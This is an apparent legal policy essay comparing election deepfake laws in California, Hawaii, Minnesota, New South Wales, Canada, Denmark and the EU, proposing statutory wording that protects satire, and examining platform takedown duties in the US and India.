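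California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. The state appealed only the ruling against AB 2655, the platform law, which a lower court had blocked because of a federal statute on platforms' liability. That appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents responded in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case history lists no decision after that. The opponents have also asked the judges to hold that AB 2655 violates free speech. If the court considers that argument, it could comment on terms used in both laws, such as "reasonably likely" harm.

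The injunction against AB 2839 is narrower than the judge's reasoning. It stops state officials from enforcing the law against the three named plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. It does not repeal the statute, so anyone else who faced a claim would have a strong precedent to cite but might still have to pay a lawyer.

### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law, signed in 2024, seemed more careful in two respects. It covered a clip only if it would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe the person had really said or done what it showed. It also did not require harm to a candidate. Changing how people voted was enough, so a flattering fake could be illegal too. Judge Shanlyn Park nevertheless held the law unconstitutional on 30 January 2026 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*.

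*Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the text of the law and much of the ruling. Hawaii's Act 191 banned distributing materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing voters' behaviour. It applied in even-numbered years, from the first working day of February until the November general election. Violators could face criminal and civil penalties and private lawsuits.

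The law was supposed to cover advertisements, but its definition didn't depend on payment. Almost any communication qualified if it identified a candidate or ballot question and argued for one side, though bumper stickers were exempt. A voter's Facebook post could therefore count as an advertisement for about nine months of every election year.

Hawaii's law required only a risk of harm, an even weaker standard than the reasonable likelihood required by California's AB 2839. Park held that this took the law outside defamation and fraud, which normally require actual or tangible harm. The wording also made the law vague, because speakers would have to estimate political risk before posting, and enforcement officials would then make their own estimates, which their political preferences could influence.

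Park accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*), but she found that Hawaii had other ways to pursue it, such as publishing corrections, running a database of deceptive content or teaching people to recognise fakes. Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes are realistic, stick in the memory and spread too quickly for corrections to keep up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation also spreads quickly, and that fact-checking by other users reduces engagement with it.

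Park acknowledged that the evidence conflicted but ruled for the plaintiffs because the burden of proof was on Hawaii. The state's expert had agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. American courts do not accept cost as a reason to restrict speech. The legislative record also contained no sign that Hawaii had considered alternatives before it passed the law.

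California's expert had made the same concession about media literacy in almost the same words. Alliance Defending Freedom represented The Babylon Bee in both cases, and the two rulings rest on similar evidence and arguments, so they are not independent tests of whether counter-speech works.

Hawaii also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was unprotected defamation. The state meant this to make the law look modest, but it helped the other side, because Park concluded that existing defamation law could probably deal with those cases. Drafters who stress that a new offence resembles an old one make it harder to explain why the new one is needed.

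The plaintiffs pointed to Hawaii's existing election fraud statute, which prohibits knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about the time, date, place or means of voting. Such a rule would cover the fake news report that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the Irish presidential election, whether its maker used AI, an actor or a printed leaflet. It also applies whether or not the lie hurt a candidate. Of the laws discussed in these cases, the statute is the best model for drafters.

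One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, planned to post an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green, along with images of Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". Calvert treats all the images as satire. The signs are an obvious joke, but some voters might believe the endorsement. Park's ruling protects O'Brien from Act 191 but leaves open whether a law limited to deliberate deception could cover a false endorsement.

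### Minnesota's law, which no court has judged

Minnesota passed its law in 2023, before the other two, and it is still enforceable, though no court has approved it. The law makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake within 90 days before an election if the distributor knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake, lacks the depicted person's consent, and intends "to injure a candidate or influence the result". The clip must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The legislature later extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the period after absentee voting begins.

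Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued over Minnesota's election deepfake law in September 2024. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeal court, refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit continued, giving a separate reason for each plaintiff. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of the decision, *Kohls v. Ellison*.

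Kohls lacked standing, meaning he had not shown an injury of his own that the court could remedy. His videos carried a parody label, so a reasonable person would not believe them and the law did not cover them. He argued that the law would also reduce his income by discouraging others from sharing his work. But users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he had no evidence that anyone had held back.

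Franson did have standing, because she had shared Elon Musk's post of the video, which Musk had not labeled as a parody. She lost because she sued 16 months after voting for the law herself in May 2023, and the judges found no good explanation for the delay. They added that the lower court could still decide whether the law is constitutional and whether to block it permanently.

The court declined to give the plaintiffs the guidance they had hoped for on the free speech question, saying it does not give guidance on matters it doesn't need to decide. Neither supporters nor opponents of deepfake bans can therefore cite the case as a judgment on Minnesota's wording.

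Courts reached different conclusions about the same Harris video under Minnesota's and California's laws. The Eighth Circuit treated the label as part of the clip and held that Minnesota's offence did not cover labelled parody. In California, Judge Mendez considered how people had reacted to the plaintiffs' videos and held that AB 2839 covered the videos. The Eighth Circuit's reading protects the original satirist better, but anyone who reposts the video without its label risks liability.

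Franson knew that the video was fake, and a court could easily infer that a politician who mocks Harris during a campaign wants to influence the result. Almost everyone who posts about an election wants that, so the intent requirement excludes very little. The law doesn't require proof that she wanted anyone to believe Harris had said the words.

The penalty makes this omission more serious. A state or local candidate who violates the law must give up a nomination or elected office and cannot hold an appointed office in the future. A legislator could lose her seat for reposting a video, and an official from the opposing party might decide whether to prosecute her.

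If a court does reach the constitutional question, Minnesota will face the same demand for evidence as California and Hawaii. But one of its two expert declarations cited an article that did not exist, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The expert, Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT, which generated the fake citation. The judge excluded the declaration, which argued that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. That argument may still be right, but the state lost half of its expert evidence on the issue that decided the other cases.

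The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal. The lower court then put the case on hold to coordinate it with a similar lawsuit by X Corp., the owner of the social network X. Roth and Gotsis reported that X Corp.'s case was still undecided in April 2026.

### New South Wales

The parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, passed its own offence on 26 March 2026, a year before the next state election. It applies only from the issue of the writ, which formally starts the election, until 6 pm on polling day. This period lasts a few weeks, much shorter than the American windows, but the offence is broader than any of the three American laws.

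Section 189A makes it an offence to publish or distribute digitally generated electoral material that simulates a real person doing something they did not do. "Electoral material" means anything intended to affect an election or influence a voter, or capable of doing so. The section covers only content that AI substantially generated or significantly altered, so it does not apply to a photograph forged by hand. The maximum penalty for an individual is a fine of A$6,600, six months in prison, or both. A companion offence in section 189B covers realistic AI material without a label.

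Section 189A does not require that anyone could believe the clip, that the publisher meant to deceive, or that the clip could cause harm. Its main protection for satire is an exclusion for cartoons and animated drawings. During a state election, reposting the clip of Peter Dutton dancing for nuclear power would probably be an offence despite the clip's label, unless a court decided that it didn't purport to depict the real Dutton.

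In New South Wales, the written consent of the person depicted is a defence. A candidate can therefore authorise a deepfake of himself speaking fluent Mandarin, but a critic would need his permission to show him snoring in parliament. Judge Mendez objected to California's law because it punished only harmful fakes. The consent defence raises a similar problem, because it lets politicians choose which fakes of themselves are lawful, and few will agree to one that mocks them.

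The other defence covers people who had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the law. It would protect a printer or a delivery company, but not a newspaper that prints a fake resignation video to expose it, because the editors know what they are publishing. Roth and Gotsis list no defence for news reporting, although Dan's experiment suggests that journalists' fact checks are among the best remedies.

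In 2024, Senator David Pocock released deepfakes of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Peter Dutton to show how easy deepfakes were to make and to call for a ban. If he did the same with state candidates during a New South Wales election, without their consent, he could be committing an offence under the kind of law he wanted.

Australia has no constitutional guarantee of free speech like the First Amendment, but its High Court has found that the Constitution implies a freedom of political communication. A law that burdens that freedom is valid only if it has a legitimate purpose and is reasonably appropriate and adapted to achieving it. In 2013 the High Court used this test to strike down a New South Wales rule that only people on the electoral roll could make political donations. It found the rule broad and not obviously directed at corruption.

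Most of the parliamentary debate on the deepfake offences was about this freedom. The opposition proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government refused, saying the bill was already limited enough not to suppress "robust political debate, satire, parody or legitimate opinion". A defence of truth would have been of little use, because the scene in a deepfake never took place, but fair comment could have protected a photorealistic parody. Section 189A doesn't contain the protection the government described.

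The section's main defence in court would be that it applies only for a short period and aims to protect voters from deception. The Australian test is also less strict than American strict scrutiny. But the same Act contains a milder alternative, the label under section 189B. If that label is enough to protect voters from a realistic AI-generated event, the state will have to explain why a labelled clip of a politician still deserves up to six months in prison. The Dutton clip would make a strong test case for the challengers.

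Australian drafters had other models. South Australia's 2024 offence has a similar core but covers only electoral advertisements and carries a fine of up to A$5,000 with no prison term. A federal bill from the same year would have covered only materially misleading depictions of candidates that purported to be factual, and it excluded communications whose dominant purpose was satirical. Its wording was much closer to an offence of deception, although its civil penalties went up to A$330,000. The bill lapsed in March 2025 without a debate.

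### Drafting choices and outcomes

| Choice | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 | Minnesota | New South Wales, s 189A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | 120 days before an election, sometimes 60 days after | February to November in even-numbered years | 90 days before an election or party convention, and once absentee voting begins | Issue of the writ to 6 pm on polling day |
| Knowledge | Knowing distribution, with malice | Recklessness | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | No intent to deceive; limited defence for people not involved in the content |
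| Harm | Reasonably likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the result | Risk of harm to a candidate or of changing votes | None required | None required |
| Complainant | The state or any recipient | The state or private plaintiffs | Prosecutors; the attorney general, county or city attorneys, the person depicted or an injured candidate can also seek an injunction | Criminal prosecution |
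| Subject matter | Candidates, officials, ballots and voting equipment | Advocacy about candidates or ballot questions | Realistic fakes of any individual | AI depictions of real people in electoral material |
| Outcome | Unconstitutional, August 2025; injunction protects three plaintiffs | Unconstitutional, January 2026; permanent injunction | In force; constitutional question undecided | In force; no ruling yet |

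Courts have ruled on the merits of two bans, California's and Hawaii's, and struck down both. The other two remain in force without a ruling on whether they are constitutional, and Minnesota's wording has several of the features that the courts rejected.

The time window matters because American judges trust counter-speech so much. The doctrine comes from a 1927 opinion that recommends more speech "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". Hawaii's nine-month window leaves plenty of time for that. The two days before the New Hampshire primary left much less, although Connolly denied the false report late in her campaign and still won. A short window would give a state its best argument that corrections cannot work. It should start when early voting opens, because from that day a lie about voting can make people lose their votes.

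A broad offence cannot survive in court just because it applies only for a short period, however. The most defensible rule for the final days of a campaign would punish anyone who knowingly misleads voters about how, when or whether they can vote, or about whether a candidate is still running. It would cover the Biden call and the Connolly report but not the Harris parody. It would also not cover a convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe, released the night before the vote. The candidate could sue for defamation but would not get a judgment until long after the count.

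## Ways to write satire into the law

The government of New South Wales told parliament that its deepfake offence would not suppress satire, but the law as passed protects little beyond cartoons. Other legislatures have tried four ways of writing the protection into the statute. A law can cover only media that people would mistake for real, give accused satirists a defence, exempt satire unless it does serious harm, or permit satire only if it is labelled.

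These techniques differ in who must prove what and in how soon they protect a satirist. Michael Dickinson's case in Turkey showed that a protection starting only at trial can come too late.

| Technique | Example | Who proves what | When a satirist is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Minnesota's election law | The prosecution proves that a reasonable person would believe the clip | From the start, if the police read the definition correctly |
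| Defence | Canada's C-25 | The prosecution proves an intent to mislead; the accused proves obvious parody or satire | If the defence is needed, at trial |
| Exemption with an override | Denmark's copyright bill | The person imitated sues; the court decides whether the clip is satire and whether it is dangerous misinformation | No criminal case, but no certainty before a civil judgment |
| Label | California's AB 2839 | The satirist has to have used the prescribed label | On publication with the label; otherwise the exemption is lost |

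### A definition that leaves satire out

Minnesota's election law makes believability part of the offence, so the prosecution has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and someone who made an obvious joke does not have to prove anything. Because of this requirement, the Eighth Circuit found that the law did not cover Christopher Kohls's labelled parody.

How well this works depends on what viewers must believe for the law to apply. Canada's new election offence covers an image "likely to be mistaken for an image of" a listed person, such as a party leader. A photorealistic picture of a party leader riding a moose into parliament could be mistaken for an image of the leader even though nobody thinks the ride took place. A sensible judge would probably consider the whole scene, but the wording does not require it.

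Denmark's commentary on its proposal is more helpful. The Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark notified to the European Union, covers only "realistic" imitations, those that people could confuse with the real person. The commentary says this depends on how far the imitation departs from reality. Discreet fangs or elven ears may not prevent confusion, but neon green skin with pink eyes probably would. For satire, it adds that a court may consider the words, acts, objects and places in the clip, and whether the scene could have happened. Those factors would protect the moose picture, but they appear only in the commentary, and police officers and platform moderators will usually read only the statute. The definition in the statute should depend on whether people would believe that the depicted event had happened.

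Even a good definition does not protect jokes that some viewers would believe, such as Dawn O'Brien's fake Trump endorsement. To protect those jokes, the law also needs an element covering the publisher's intent.

### A defence: Canada's C-25

Canada's Strong and Free Elections Act, known as Bill C-25, became law on 18 June 2026, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (2026). It rewrote an older offence of impersonating people involved in elections. In the text published by Department of Justice Canada, section 480.1 makes it a crime to do any of the following "with intent to mislead":

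- falsely claim to be one of the listed people, or cause someone else to do so
- create an image that is likely to be mistaken for one of them
- create an imitation of their voice that is likely to be mistaken for the real one, or a recording that falsely represents anything they said
- distribute, transmit or publish such an image, imitation or recording.

The list covers party leaders, candidates and people seeking to become candidates, as well as the Chief Electoral Officer and other election staff. It rightly leaves out ministers as such, although most will be covered as candidates at some point. The offence applies all year round and also outside Canada. The Act kept its existing maximum penalties, which are a C$20,000 fine and a year in prison after a summary trial, or C$50,000 and five years under the more serious procedure (Department of Justice Canada, 2019).

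The intent requirement is satirists' main protection. The prosecution has to prove intent to deceive, so a comedian who wanted to make people laugh without fooling them isn't guilty. California's and Hawaii's bans had no protection as strong. But section 480.1 doesn't say what the victim must be misled about. A prosecutor could argue that a satirical clip was meant to mislead voters about a candidate's policies, even if nobody was supposed to think the candidate had really spoken. Senator Jon Ossoff might make the same argument about the ad that showed him having beauty treatments.

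The Act then exempts people who would otherwise be guilty "if they establish" that the material was "manifestly for the purpose of parody or satire". BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* describes this as a defence for imitations with the intent of parody or satire, but the Act also requires that the satirical purpose be manifest and that the accused prove it.

The exception usually adds nothing, because people are unlikely to mistake a clip that is manifestly a parody for the real thing, and its maker is unlikely to have wanted them to. It matters mainly for recordings that falsely represent what somebody said, because that part of the offence, unlike the parts on images and voice imitations, does not require that anyone could be fooled. For example, an impressionist's sketch in which a party leader confesses to hating hockey is a recording of words the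 leader never said, so only the exception or the lack of an intent to mislead would protect the impressionist.

The exception could also make satirists easier to convict. The Act requires the prosecution to prove that the accused meant to mislead, but requires the accused to prove that they were joking, which is nearly the same question. A judge who is unsure whether a deadpan clip was a joke ought to acquit, because the prosecution has not proved intent. But the exception could lead the judge to convict because the accused failed to prove satire.

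Canadian courts may still accept a law that makes defendants prove their work is satire. In *R v Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a hate speech law that required defendants who relied on truth to prove it. The judges found that this limited the presumption of innocence, but a majority upheld it as a justified limit. The government's constitutional assessment, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026), argues that the new offences catch "only intentional, blameworthy actions" and mostly affect "lower value expression". That fairly describes a forged concession speech, but satire of candidates is far from lower-value expression, and the assessment does not mention the satire exception or the burden of proof.

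The larger problem is timing, because a defence that the accused must establish at trial does not stop an investigation or a charge. The Act sets no time limit for prosecuting this offence, so a satirist can't be sure a clip is safe even years later. During an election period, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, can also ask a court for an injunction if there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone has broken it or is about to. The people named normally get 48 hours' notice, but in urgent cases they may get none.

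Canada has one safeguard that other drafters should copy. Only the Commissioner, or someone acting under the Commissioner's direction, can start a prosecution without the written consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A candidate who feels insulted can complain, but can't prosecute the cartoonist without that consent. If the Act also required the Director to consider satire before consenting, it would protect satirists at the charging stage, when protection helps them most.

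C-25 also created an offence that has no satire clause and, on the whole, doesn't need one. Section 482.01 covers statements about how, when or for whom people can vote, among other things, if the speaker knows they are false or misleading and intends to affect the result or disrupt the election. This would probably catch a Canadian version of the false report that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. But it could also catch the old joke that the other party's supporters should vote on Wednesday, the day after the election, because the joker knows the statement is false and a partisan joker hopes to affect the result. Requiring intent to mislead voters, rather than intent to affect the result, would separate the joke from the fraud more clearly.

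### An exemption with an override: Denmark

Denmark is trying to protect faces and voices through copyright law. Most parties in its parliament agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the draft that the government notified to the EU was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026 but missed that date. The government introduced a bill in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped that the law would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The details below come from the notified draft, and the October wording may differ, although Euronews describes the same exemption and override.

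Section 73a of the draft forbids making realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The protection lasts until 50 years after the year of the person's death. It doesn't apply to imitations that are "mainly" caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism. This list is broader than Canada's, and "criticism of power" usefully covers political clips that aren't funny. The deepfakes that Senator David Pocock made to argue for a ban would probably qualify.

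The exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could, in the specific case, seriously endanger the rights or essential interests of others. According to the commentary, those interests include life, health, privacy, property and reputation.

The override's reference to reputation is dangerous because successful satire damages reputations. The ban covers only realistic imitations, so a satirist who needs the exemption has already made something that people might confuse with reality. If the clip also harms the politician, the politician can argue that it meets every part of the override, so the exemption would be weakest for the satire that needs it most. The commentary partly addresses this by saying that courts should weigh the publisher's freedom of expression against the harm, and that clear satire or clearly marked imitations should be safe. Courts would still have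 to judge unlabeled realistic satire case by case.

Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, made a related objection during the consultation. According to a parliamentary question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, it was concerned that this "exception to the exception" leaves satire and criticism of power uncertain, particularly because Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation. The questioner asked the minister about this concern, and whether the government had documented any deepfake that actually threatened Danish democracy. The second question is reasonable because the government's commentary relies heavily on that danger. It says that public figures especially need protection, and that fakes of prominent politicians or civil servants could undermine democratic debate.

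On paper, though, section 73a gives politicians no special protection, since it covers every natural person. It is also purely civil, so the person imitated can seek compensation but the police can't arrest anyone under it. A Danish satirist would therefore be at less risk of arrest than a Canadian one, but easier to hold liable, because the draft requires no intent and covers even careless sharing. Someone could be liable for reposting a parody without realising that others might believe it.

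Section 73a doesn't specify who has to prove that a clip is mainly satire, or that it is dangerous misinformation. A sensible court would require the publisher to prove satire, because the publisher relies on the exemption, and require anyone who wants to override the exemption to prove dangerous misinformation. Drafters should write this into the text.

Disputes over the exemption and the override may never reach a court. The Danish proposal is meant to supply a legal basis for the EU's procedures for removing illegal content from platforms (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and people could report unauthorised imitations to platforms as illegal content (IP Helpdesk, 2026). A platform moderator would then have to apply the exemption and the override within hours or days, with no evidence from the satirist.

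### Permission with a label

California's AB 2839 required satire to carry a label stating that the image, audio or video had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. The label had to be easy to read, no smaller than any other text on the screen, and visible for the full length of a video. In an audio recording, it had to be read aloud at the start and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording was longer than that.

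Hawaii's Act 191 allowed any covered deepfake, whatever its purpose, if it carried a disclaimer that the media had been manipulated and that the events shown did not happen. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay readable throughout. If the maker had edited existing material, the law also required a citation to the source of the unedited version. Such a citation is reasonable in a research archive, but it takes away much of the humor of a political joke.

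American judges treat rules that require labels on satire as compelled speech, meaning that the government makes people say something they otherwise wouldn't. They allow some exceptions, such as requiring an advertiser to include plain facts about its product if the requirement is not too burdensome. When Judge Mendez suspended AB 2839 in October 2024, he reasoned that this more lenient rule did not apply because parody is not commercial advertising. He added that the label would have failed even under the lenient rule, because at the required size it would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video and drowned out the message. He left in place only the spoken label for audio-only recordings, which he thought reasonable, but his final ruling in August 2025 went against the law, including the label on satire.

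In Hawaii, a voter could lawfully post a covered clip during the nine-month season only by including the disclaimer. Judge Park's ruling that the ban was unconstitutional also invalidated the disclaimer requirement.

Some label rules might still survive in the United States despite these rulings. The rules in both cases punished ordinary people as well as campaigns for leaving the label off. A short notice on paid campaign ads would be easier to defend, particularly if it named the sponsor, as many election laws already require.

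### The EU's lighter label

The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure but is less strict about satire. Under Article 50(4), which applies from 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker only has to disclose that such content exists, in an appropriate way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A satirical programme could probably do this in its opening titles or closing credits, whereas California would have required text across the picture for the whole clip.

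The AI Act is milder than the American rules in three other ways. It does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a joke for friends does not have to label it. The penalty is an administrative fine, with no prison term. Leaving off the label does not by itself make the content unlawful. The Danish draft also notes the Act's principle that the transparency duty should not be read as impeding freedom of expression or of the arts, especially in satirical work.

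The word "evidently" is the weak point, because a deadpan fake is not evidently satirical and its maker must make the full disclosure. That is defensible for a broadcaster, which has lawyers and a recognizable brand, but harder to justify for a freelance satirist who sells clips online. The freelancer is a professional user of AI, so the exemption for personal use doesn't apply. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. No authority would fine a freelancer close to that much, but the freelancer might still prefer to drop the clip.

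The European Commission has been developing a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling to go with Article 50. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon. An icon suits satire better than a written label because viewers can recognise it without reading and it doesn't explain the joke.

### Does a label ruin the joke?

Satirists have two complaints about compulsory labels, and the second is the more serious.

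The first objection is artistic. Much satire depends on the audience half believing the clip before realising what it is, and a label prevents that. Not all satire works this way, though. Kohls labelled his Harris video as parody and still attracted a very large audience. This is therefore a good objection to large, permanent labels but a weak one to a discreet label.

The second complaint is that once a law says labelled satire is lawful, police, platforms and prosecutors will tend to treat unlabelled satire as suspect and accept a missing label in place of evidence of deception. The French courts that convicted Hervé Eon reasoned in much this way, and a label rule would turn that reasoning into law. It would also hurt amateurs most, because they don't know the prescribed wording or font size.

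Supporters of labels reply that a realistic clip loses its context once someone reshares it, as the Harris video did when Elon Musk posted it. A mark inside the picture can survive a repost, unlike a caption or an account name.

This is a good argument, but drafters face an unavoidable trade-off. A small mark in the corner leaves the joke intact, but anyone can crop it out. A mark that nobody can crop out has to cover much of the picture, which spoils the joke. Forgers will ignore the rule either way, so a duty to label mainly burdens honest people and helps only with honest clips that later lose their context.

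A better way to get that benefit is to place the duty on the companies that make the tools. Article 50(2) of the AI Act already requires them to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. A platform that detects the mark could add its own notice when someone reshares the clip, so the satirist wouldn't have to. This won't always work, because editing and re-uploading can strip out some marks and forgers can choose tools that add none, but the satirist wouldn't be committing a crime when the label is missing.

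An offence can still treat a label as evidence in the speaker's favour. The Danish commentary similarly says that a clearly marked imitation will not normally create enough confusion for the ban to apply. A drafter can also state that a missing label proves nothing. Both rules apply to offences of deception, not to sexual deepfakes.

### Rewriting a weak clause

Reduced to essentials, the Canadian exception reads like this:

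> It is a defence for the accused to establish that the publication was manifestly parody or satire.

A defence for "manifestly" satirical work is weak because the accused carries the burden, "manifestly" excludes deadpan humour, and the defence helps only after a charge. A drafter can repair it in two ways, but both deal only with deception. A complete offence would also have to name a harm, such as misleading people about how to vote or obtaining money.

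The first version removes the satire clause and builds the protection into the offence:

> The prosecution must prove that
> (a) a reasonable person who came across the publication where the accused published it, and considered it as a whole, would believe that the depicted event had happened; and
> (b) the accused intended people to believe that it had happened.

The burden now rests on the prosecution throughout. "The depicted event" replaces the Canadian test of whether people would mistake the image for one of the politician, so a lifelike picture of an impossible scene is safe. "Considered it as a whole" requires courts to take account of an absurd script, which mattered in the Harris video, and "where the accused published it" stops them from blaming a comedy programme for what a stranger later does with an excerpt. Paragraph (b) ties intent to belief in the event, so wanting to hurt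 a politician or change votes is not enough. The word "satire" never appears, so judges do not have to assess the quality of a joke.

The second version keeps a satire clause, for legislators who want to say openly that they are protecting it:

> (1) This offence does not apply to satire, parody, caricature or criticism.
> (2) If there is evidence that a publication is one of these, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is not.
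> (3) A publication is not one of these if the accused intended people to believe that the depicted event had happened.
> (4) A label is evidence for the accused, but its absence is not evidence against them.
> (5) No one may bring a charge until the public prosecutor has considered this section and consented in writing.

Paragraph (1) excludes satire from the offence instead of excusing it afterwards, and "criticism" covers serious clips such as Pocock's. Under paragraph (2), once a defendant points to some evidence of satire, such as the caption, the account's history or the script, the prosecution has to disprove it. The draft drops "manifestly", so a joke that some people missed can still qualify. Paragraph (3) replaces Denmark's override. It withdraws protection from a forger who claims satire only after being caught, but the test is deception, not damage to reputation, so a politician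 can't defeat the exemption by showing that the clip hurt. Paragraph (5) moves the question of satire to the charging stage.

Under both versions, some forgers will escape, because intent is hard to prove and "I was only joking" is easy to say. Prosecutors would have to rely on circumstances such as a fake news logo, an account that poses as a broadcaster, a release on the eve of the vote, or a refusal to correct the record after people were obviously fooled. They would normally have such evidence against someone who faked a candidate's withdrawal. They would often lack it against someone who believed the clip and forwarded it, but that person should not face a criminal charge anyway.

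The first version is better for a criminal offence because it is shorter and gives the police a reason not to open a case. A civil law such as Denmark's has no prosecutor, so a legislature can adapt the second version by requiring the claimant to prove that the publisher meant people to believe the event happened. If a legislature also wants to allow claims over careless sharing, it should limit the remedies to correction or removal, so that nobody pays damages for misjudging how strangers would take a joke.

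## Removal orders, deadlines and platforms

Courts spent years on Michael Dickinson's collage and Christopher Kohls's video. Today a platform is more likely than a court to remove a satirist's clip, and it does so without publishing a judgment.

In the first half of 2025, Indian authorities asked X to take down content 29,118 times, and the company told a court that it had complied in 26,641 cases, or about 147 a day, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. The figures do not separate satire from fraud or threats. But if only one in a thousand of the removed posts was a joke, X removed about 27 jokes in six months without a charge or a trial, even while it was fighting the government's removal powers in court.

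Platforms delete so readily because the law usually punishes them for keeping an unlawful clip but not for deleting a lawful joke. Suppose a clip earns a platform $5 in advertising. US regulators can seek $53,088 for each violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so a company that considered only money would delete the clip once the chance of that penalty passed about one in 10,600. Asking a lawyer would cost more than the clip earns. This calculation overstates the pressure to delete, because companies also care about their users' goodwill, and X refused 2,477 of the Indian requests. It still explains why a satirist with a strong legal case can lose the clip.

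### The American 48-hour duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains a removal duty as well as a criminal offence. The duty has applied since 19 May 2026. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not cover email, broadband providers or sites that mostly publish content they choose themselves.

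Under U.S. federal law, only the person in the image, or someone they authorise, can ask for removal. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

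The Act gives the person who posted the image no appeal and sets no penalty for a false request. It also protects a platform from liability for removing lawful material in good faith, if the facts made the publication look unlawful. US copyright law, which Congress could have used as a model, has better safeguards. A user can contest a removal notice, and a platform that wants to keep its immunity must then normally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a removal notice can be liable for damages.

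The removal duty is also wider than the crime, as *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, noted soon after the law passed. A removal request does not have to meet the crime's tests of harm and public concern.

The removal duty may also lack a realism test. That test is part of the definition of a "digital forgery", but the duty mentions only an "intimate visual depiction". The Congressional Research Service sees two possible readings. Congress may have chosen different words on purpose, in which case the duty does not cover deepfakes at all. Or the broader term may include altered images, which the Service thinks the Act's definitions tend to support. If courts choose the second reading without adding a realism test, platforms will have to consider requests about images that nobody would mistake for real.

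South Park's scene of a naked Donald Trump shows how the removal duty could affect satire. The duty probably does not apply to the broadcaster's own site, because the broadcaster chooses what appears there, but it would apply to a video platform where a fan posted the scene. If Trump or a representative sent a request, the platform would have 48 hours to decide whether the scene, which shows him with talking genitals, counts as an intimate depiction. It could delete the scene at almost no legal risk.

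The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. It takes the second reading, telling platforms that the duty covers images "real or fake". On the day enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It also advised platforms to give each request a number and send victims updates, but did not mention notifying the person who posted the image.

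The FTC sent letters to Meta, Apple, X, TikTok and other large companies, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. The FTC also warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools that they seemed to offer victims no way to request removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had neither acted nor replied within 48 hours. These are warnings and calls for evidence, so it is too early to tell how platforms will treat borderline images when a fine is a real prospect.

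### India's three-hour rule

India gives platforms much less time and covers far more speech. The government amended its IT Rules, which set the conditions for platforms' legal immunity, and the changes took effect on 20 February 2026. *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), an analysis by the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, describes them.

The rules regulate "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that a viewer could not distinguish from a real person or event, whether or not it was made with AI. The definition excludes text, routine editing and changes that improve accessibility, but the law firm lists no exclusion for satire.

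Permitted synthetic media must carry a prominent label. The government dropped an earlier plan for a mark covering 10% of the image. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. Services that help people make or share synthetic media must also block certain content. According to the law firm's summary, this includes anything that "falsely depicts a person or real-world event", which, read literally, covers every deepfake.

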